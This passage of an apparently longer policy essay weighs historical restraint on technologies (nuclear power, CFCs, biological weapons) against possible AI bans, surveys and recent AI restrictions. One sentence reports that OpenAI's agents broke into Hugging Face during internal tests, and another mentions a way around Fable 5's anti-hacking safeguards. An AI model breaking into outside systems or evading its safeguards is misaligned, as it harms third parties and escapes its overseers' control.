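*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records from power plants and machine learning to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that deaths from air pollution made up $8.7 billion of this. AI Impacts gives the other main costs as $1.6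 billion for running the replacement plants and $1.8 billion for their carbon emissions. Germany also gained about $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents.

The total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The $8.7 billion for 1,100 deaths works out to about $8 million each, and halving that value would cut the total by more than $4 billion. The version published as Jarvis et al. (2022) gives a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it made room for wind and solar power. If so, comparing Germany with one that kept its reactors and changed nothing else would overstate the cost.

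Even the bottom of the range, €3 billion a year, is hard to justify. If a serious accident would cost €500 billion, closing the reactors would be worth that much only if it prevented at least one accident every 170 years on average. The world's commercial reactors have had two accidents of that severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years, which suggests one every thousand years for a group of ten reactors.

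Germany's ban on nuclear power held but probably did more harm than good, because policymakers did not account for what would replace it. Belgium had also planned to close its reactors, but its parliament repealed the plan in 2025.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect the volunteers, so they need fewer people and can finish in about two months. In the United States, such trials need approval from ethics committees called institutional review boards. Congress created the boards in 1974 after several scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

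The boards have slowed these trials but not stopped them. Researchers ran at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in one, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster trials could have brought vaccines two months earlier. It spreads the pandemic's total cost and deaths in the United States evenly over 25 months, so two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A second method compares death rates before and after vaccines arrived and gives only 20,000 lives. AI Impacts thinks both are underestimates, but the first assumes that an earlier vaccine would have prevented two months of average deaths. Many Americans still died of COVID once vaccines were available, with 430,000 deaths in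 the second year compared with 540,000 in the first.

The estimate of two months saved is also doubtful, because it assumes that preparations could have been complete by July. AI Impacts says that preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight, because researchers must grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose. Even with eight months of preparation, researchers who started in January 2020 would have been ready in September and finished in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another estimate, of one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life saved, but the second range is just 720,000 years for each month. Large savings would have required governments to prepare before the pandemic or accept more danger to the volunteers.

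### Why people held back

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for causes common to the three cases, the first of which is social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would lose its standing with doctors and might not survive. Norms work best when they support an enforceable rule, but they tend to be local, which is why France built reactors while Italy closed them.

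Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, because officials and the public defer to them and few people are involved. This makes restraint easy both to start and to end, as Crutzen's paper showed.

People treat accidents as warnings. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite Tuskegee, though it is hard to tell how much these events created the opposition and how much they just gave it good examples. People also do not always draw a sensible lesson from an accident. Chernobyl was a strong argument for safer reactor designs, but much of the public took it as an argument against having reactors at all.

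Regulators are also more cautious than the public might want, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for delaying something useful. A review board gets little credit for allowing research that leads to a great discovery, but it may become infamous if the research goes badly. An AI regulator with the same incentives would resist pressure to approve reasonable projects as much as reckless ones.

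Restricting a technology's use can slow its development too. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. With few new reactors under construction, the American nuclear industry stopped learning, and its high costs then became another reason not to build. This may apply less to AI, since a company could develop a dangerous model with little outside use.

AI Impacts' main doubt about these cases is whether any single actor had much to gain from the technology. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but no company could charge the world for it. Cleaner air benefits everyone near a power plant, not just the owner. Pfizer might have earned billions more from an earlier vaccine, or it might only have sold the same doses slightly sooner. If no single actor could collect more than a small share of the value, these cases show how people resist a temptation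 of perhaps $10 billion, not $1 trillion. AI companies already charge for their products, so the people deciding whether to continue have much more to lose by stopping.

### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Three cases are too few to show how often restraint happens. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been collecting more and counts about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples including nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, radioactive dust as a weapon, and a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

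The obvious objection is that developers dropped many of these technologies because they were expensive, useless or unprofitable, which took no self-restraint. Maas also suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation.

Maas concedes that cost and doubts about feasibility explain some cases, and politics or infighting others. But he argues that historians also err by assuming that anything nobody built must have been unworkable. Abandoned projects leave few records, so there may be many more than we know of. But nobody can use missing records to estimate how often people give up something valuable.

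Nuclear weapons are the strongest example on the list. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and most ended without a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many governments gave up under pressure from a superpower or in return for its protection, which is evidence that outsiders can sometimes make restraint worthwhile. Most countries that already had the weapons kept them.

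### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful, profitable chemicals that companies put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

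The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Governments tightened it into a ban as substitutes became available, requiring rich countries to stop production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Asthma inhalers got extra time because patients depended on them. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation, but in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. It could earn money by selling their replacements.

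Countries also had little to gain by staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and a fund paid poorer members' extra costs. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

Compliance was easy to measure. Governments report how much they produce, import and export, and scientists can check those reports independently by sampling the air. It took scientists until 2018 to announce that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

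*Lessons for COP30* credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The ban had one serious side effect: some replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce too. The ban still passes both tests better than any other case here, although people gave up very little because their refrigerators kept working.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

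The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so legality often depends on the user's purpose, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check it. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

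The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, but Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

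The treaty reinforced a strong norm against biological weapons, and no government now openly defends having them. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little need of biological ones. But the treaty failed to stop the state with the largest programme, and it gave the other states no way to detect this.

States tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already gives states a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but that states would find it hard to agree on new duties now.

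### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have also voluntarily paused research while they worked out safety rules. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut, and colleagues asked what would happen if it escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

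In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to end the pause and manage the risks instead. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms, and wanted some work done only with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved less dangerous than scientists had feared. By 1982 patients were using human insulin made by bacteria.

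The pause required little sacrifice and lasted only about seven months. It held because the field was small, few companies had money at stake, and most of the researchers relied on public grants. They also had a precise list of experiments to postpone and well-established methods for containing microbes. The episode shows that a pause can give people enough time to agree on rules when they already have some idea of what the rules should be. It cannot show that a pause prevents disasters, because the experiments proved safer than anyone could have known in 1974.

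### How often treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is based on a search for every study that had measured a treaty's results. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies (Steven Hoffman, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders), then combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable benefit overall.

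The team also compared ways of getting treaty members to comply. Rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference, but enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was associated with better results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

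This advice rests on limited evidence. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the review covered 20 treaties on trade and finance, five on the environment and 28 on other subjects. (*Lessons for COP30* describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties that exist.) Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, only two had enforcement, both of them environmental, so none of the security treaties had any. Claiming that enforcement would make an arms treaty or an AI treaty work therefore means extrapolating from two environmental treaties to a very different subject.

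Governments also choose which treaties to join, which makes effects hard to measure. If they join only those they already meant to obey, a treaty will seem to work even when it changes nothing. If repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win praise, the treaties may seem to do harm. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts this problem but argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and change what they do. Treaties that nearly every country has joined are even harder to study, because few countries are left for comparison. A treaty with no measurable benefit may therefore still have one, so the review is better evidence against assuming that a treaty will work than against trying one.

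### Which conditions AI meets

*Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* summarises three conditions that Hoffman and the researcher John-Arne Røttingen earlier identified for treaties with social aims to work. Members need a reason of their own to comply, institutions must reward compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups must keep pressing for action. The Montreal Protocol met all three. The cases above suggest a more detailed list.

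| Condition | Where it helped restraint | Where its absence did harm | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute provides most of the benefit | CFCs | German nuclear power, which coal partly replaced | Mostly no; older models can do some of the work |
| Outsiders can detect a breach | CFCs; nuclear reactors | Biological weapons | Partly; large data centres are visible, but what their chips compute is much harder to verify |
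| Breaking the ban or staying out is costly | CFCs, through trade rules | Biological weapons | Not yet, though control of chip supplies could make it so |
| No single actor can capture much of the value | Geoengineering | – | No |
| A small group of experts controls the work | Recombinant DNA; geoengineering before 2006 | Geoengineering, once a startup acted alone | Partly; few companies build frontier models, but the research field is large |
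| The people who must hold back believe the danger threatens them too | CFCs; recombinant DNA | – | Disputed |

Frontier AI is therefore a harder case than CFCs, mainly because it is profitable and has no good substitute. Its best feature is its dependence on large amounts of computing power from a specialised supply chain, which Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers a significant source of leverage. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.)

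Carlsmith also questions the common belief that rivals will always race. In one invented example, a country that races to build superintelligence while its rival holds back runs a 50% risk of human extinction, but the risk is only 10% if both go slowly. If extinction is worth 0 and a future that the country leads is worth 1, racing is worth 0.5 and going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future. So when the rival holds back, the country should too if it values a shared future at more than about 0.56. But if the rival races, going slowly means a 60% risk of extinction and otherwise a future led by the rival, so racing looks better.

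Restraint could thus be in both countries' interests and still fail because neither trusted the other, or because one government did not believe in the risk. Distrust can be justified, since the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Inspections would not convince a sceptical government that the risk is real.

A ban on superintelligence might also have to work better than any of these bans did. Two nuclear plants carry about twice the risk of one, so a rule that prevents most construction prevents most of the risk. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough. Bans on particular uses of AI can be less effective and still work, because stopping nine in ten harmful uses would usually prevent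 most of the harm.

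## Bans and withdrawals of AI systems so far

Governments have blocked particular AI products and forbidden particular uses. Researchers have estimated the cost of one of these bans, Italy's block of ChatGPT.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing huge amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, and the authority lifted the block four weeks later, after the company responded to its concerns.

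The block came suddenly and affected only one country, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a similar place from the change in the affected one. For example, if Italian programmers' output fell from 100 to 90 in the week of the block, while French programmers' output fell from 100 to 96 because Easter was coming, the estimated effect of the block would be a fall of 6, not 10. This estimate is valid only if output in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the block, which researchers check by looking at earlier weeks.

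Three studies applied the method to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covered more than 8,000 users. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000. The largest study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), covered 88,022.

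| Study | Italy compared with | Time studied after the block began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria and France | Five working days | Software releases down about 50% for two days among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days | No overall change in output; less experienced users did more, and experienced users resolved fewer reported problems |
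| Bonabi and colleagues | France and Portugal | The four weeks of the block and four weeks afterwards | Output down 6.4% during the block, and down 15.2% among the newest quarter of users |

The 50% figure is much less impressive than it sounds. A release is a finished version of a program that other people can download, and on a typical day only 2.4% of the users with an organisation published one. The block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant result among the 16 main comparisons (four measures, two groups of users and two periods). At the usual 5% threshold, 16 comparisons would produce 0.8 significant results on average by chance alone. The 2024 paper does not repeat the figure among its main results.

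The two later studies differ on beginners. In the 2024 paper, users who had joined GitHub since 2017 were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days of the block, and the gain then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not recognise, but cannot rule out that it had only distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners lost the most, and that their output had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended.

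Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timescale, since four days is short for a software project. But they also report a 7.9% fall in the first week, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, so a programmer who went from ten changes to eight would have looked unaffected. But they report a similar pattern when they counted actions instead, so this difference in measurement may not explain much either.

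The 6.4% figure is also less certain than it looks. The weekly falls were 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, so the loss did not build up steadily. Italian output relative to the other countries was 6% to 7% higher seven and eight weeks before the block than just before it, so differences of that size can arise without a ban. Comparing the block with only the four weeks before it would give a fall of roughly 4%.

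Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT raised "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But this measure did not fall significantly during the block. It rose above its earlier level only after the block, when programmers had the same access as before, so access alone cannot explain the rise.

### What investors did

During the block, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than those of similar European firms, according to a study described by Washington University in St. Louis. Small and new firms did worse than large, established ones. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices also widened, which suggests that investors were less well informed. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, reports that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts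 than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

Losing a chatbot for a month can hardly have made these firms 8.7% less valuable. If a firm is worth 20 years of its current profits, losing an entire month's profit would lower its value by about 0.4%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or more regulation, or other news may have hurt the same industries that April. The finding about analysts is more convincing because it comes from comparing analysts who cover the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the peer-reviewed version by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, focuses on that finding.

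Jeremy Bertomeu, one of the researchers, concludes that the case shows what can go wrong when regulators skip cost-benefit analysis. That is a fair criticism of how the authority decided, but neither this study nor the GitHub studies measured the benefit to privacy, so they cannot show that the block did more harm than good. The block did get OpenAI to respond to the authority within a month.

### Why four weeks say little about a lasting ban

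Italians could get around the block or use another AI tool. Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the block began, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say the chatbots Claude and Bard did too, but Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, and these dates make their account more believable. They found no clear sign that programmers had switched to Copilot.

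The studies therefore estimate the effect of making one product harder to reach, and the effect of losing AI altogether could be much larger. A longer ban would also give people time to adapt. Companies might train staff to work without the product, buy a permitted one or move work abroad, none of which is worth doing for a month-long ban. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the block began, and an agent that can finish a week of skilled work would be harder to give up.

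### Why governments cancelled their own systems

Organisations have stopped using many AI systems without any national ban. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 cases in which governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or forbidden the use of automated decision systems. These computer systems help officials make decisions or make decisions in their place. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, then studied 12 cases in detail.

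More than half of the cases, 32, were in policing and law, and half of those involved agencies that stopped using facial recognition. Another 12 were in welfare and benefit fraud detection. Redden and colleagues recorded every reason they found for each case, so one case can appear in several rows.

| Reason for stopping | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
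| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| A critical government review | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |
| Problems with buying or owning the system | 6 |
| The company withdrew it | 3 |

"Legal action" here covers more than lawsuits. In nine of the 19 cases, a city council voted to ban facial recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning by civil society groups.

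The most common reason for cancelling a system is encouraging, because it means officials can recognise a bad system and drop it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside researchers to evaluate software that predicted burglaries, and stopped using it partly because of their findings. But governments cancelled 31 of the 61 systems only after they were in use, and some had already done great damage.

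Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with tax records by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six appeared to have been earning while claiming. The government demanded repayment from thousands of people who did not owe it, and left them to prove that they didn't. The scheme ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press reports and legal challenges. In Michigan, a system wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a fraud-detection system the government had adopted in 2014, violated human rights.

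We cannot estimate from these cases how often governments abandon automated systems, because few governments publish a list of the ones they use. Contracts that agencies quietly let expire leave little evidence, so the method favours cancellations that journalists and campaigners noticed, and it probably exaggerates these groups' influence. A system like Robodebt needs only simple arithmetic, so its failure is better evidence about how officials use computers than about modern AI.

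### The bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the most prominent set of bans on uses of AI. Article 5 forbids companies from selling AI systems for the practices below, and forbids anyone from using AI systems professionally for these practices. Most of the bans have conditions or exceptions.

| Forbidden practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
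| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Only if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality |
| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | None |
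| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Some sorting of lawfully obtained data remains legal |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Allowed for some serious crimes, threats and searches for victims |
| Making realistic intimate images of people without consent | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
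| Making child sexual abuse material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |

The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only 18 months later, on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, usually within 15 working days.

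Three kinds of authority enforce the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles systems from companies that also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A separate supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities handle all other systems. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 national contact points on the official list in March 2026.

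Nobody yet has good evidence that Article 5 reduces harm. In the first official review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), member states said they lacked the practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. The Commission also looked at 3,791 incidents from an international database, but most entries came from press reports and were too brief to classify reliably. Companies may have dropped forbidden products in advance, which would count as a success, but the review does not measure this.

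The two newest bans show how quickly legislators can act on a visible harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law, after sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok had spread on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 5 did not cover such image generators then, but it did less than eleven months later. On the first day of the bans, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), though the Commission's guidelines on the bans were still in draft.

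These bans also require companies to manage their products. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company offering a general image generator breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without much technical effort, and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The ability to make the images is not enough by itself to make the generator illegal. A company can therefore keep selling its product if it filters the output and corrects misuse. This avoids banning a useful tool altogether, but inspectors will have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which is as hard under a ban as under any other rule.

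### The American restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, based on a copy of the letter, reports that it threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

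The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company disabled the models that evening.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds for the restriction. A 2018 export control law lets the Commerce Department set interim limits on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Existing export regulations let it require a licence for products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Applying these powers to an AI model was new, and so was treating access over the internet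 as an export. No court ruled on either interpretation before the restriction ended.

Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. It said the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check the claim. The company still supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

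On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's initial release to vetted partners.

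Anthropic's other models kept working during the shutdown, which limited the disruption to customers. 9to5Mac reports that new sessions in Claude products ran on the customer's chosen default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8. No study like those of the Italian block has measured how much work the restriction disrupted, and there is no public evidence that it prevented an attack.

### Why bans on development are different

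Bans on nuclear power and CFCs have lasted for decades, whereas the best-documented bans on AI products ended within a month and the EU's bans on certain uses of AI are new. Still, the AI product bans show that a government can remove a product quickly when one company runs it on its own computers. The American order was harder to evade than the Italian one because Anthropic had switched its models off everywhere in June 2026, while Italians could still reach ChatGPT by connecting through another country. Neither order could have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

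Development is harder to police than sales because it happens before there are customers to notice it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests, so a ban on selling the models would not have prevented the attack. The ban on building superintelligence that some campaigners and lawmakers propose would need inspectors who could tell what a company was training.

Companies would also have more reason to resist a ban on training new models. Anthropic kept its models and researchers throughout the 18-day restriction and could resume service as soon as it ended. A developer that stops training new models may lose its lead to a rival that continues, and lifting the ban would not restore that lead.

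Narrow bans have mostly followed visible harm, such as a government collecting money for wrongful debts, which it could at least repay. A ban meant to prevent extinction would have to be in place before the harm occurred.

The Italian studies also do not show what people would lose from a ban on development. They estimate the loss from taking away a tool that people already used, but a ban on developing better models could leave every existing tool in place. Users might lose nothing at first, but they would miss later improvements, and that loss could grow every year. A comparison of Italian and French programmers over a few weeks in 2023 cannot measure it.

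## What researchers and the public say in surveys

Surveys can record what AI researchers expect and which policies voters might accept. Either group may be wrong, and nobody can yet observe what people would lose or avoid by not building better AI models.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports their answers. According to VentureBeat, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but about 58% considered extremely bad outcomes a real possibility. If the same people answered both questions, at least 26% must have held both views.

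AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The group analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Both surveys asked how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 wording and results for this question.

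| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

Researchers' views changed much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. In the later survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if a few more had chosen 5%. The mean, which does not jump between round numbers, rose by about two percentage points.

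Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that there is no expert consensus to trust. One of Hanania's readers replies that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. That is right about spending on safety but wrong about whether to take the risk at all, because the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model with γ = 2 was 4.9%, which lies between those two figures. Another reader makes the better point that some researchers may give low figures because they expect governments to step in, in which case those figures are no argument against stepping in.

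### Who answers, and what they are asked

Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so the result represents the whole group only if they would have answered similarly. Of those who replied, 51% gave an answer of at least 10%. If only 20% of the others would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, explaining that in 2023 the group looked up demographic details of many non-respondents to check whether the sample was representative. The check is useful, but it cannot detect whether respondents hold different opinions from non-respondents of the same age, country and field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates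 Apocalyptic Risks*. If others refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts also thinks the sample contains too few people from the companies building frontier AI, because those companies now publish less, and nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the figures.

Self-selected samples can be much further off. The audience at the Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion, three times the 2023 survey's figure. The organisers had changed the question slightly and ran their survey over two years later, but much of the difference probably came from who attends a talk on existential risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. One put the chance of extinction at about half and another at 10% or more. Palisade Research,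 the nonprofit that published the interviews, admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

Wording changes the answers even when the respondents are the same. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, they put the even chance at 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts is not sure of the reason either. People who give such different answers to nearly the same question probably do not have a precise view on it, and their figures for extinction deserve the same caution.

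### Smaller surveys of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks surely overlap, which lowers the combined figure, but it would still be alarming.

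"Catastrophe" here can mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack and one who expects a pandemic could give the same answer, so their answers are not comparable to estimates of extinction.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The two figures are compatible because the second also includes people who favoured stopping. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to be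 good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely bad effect. Even if the respondents were a random sample, each percentage could be off by almost ten points.

### Researchers' record as forecasters

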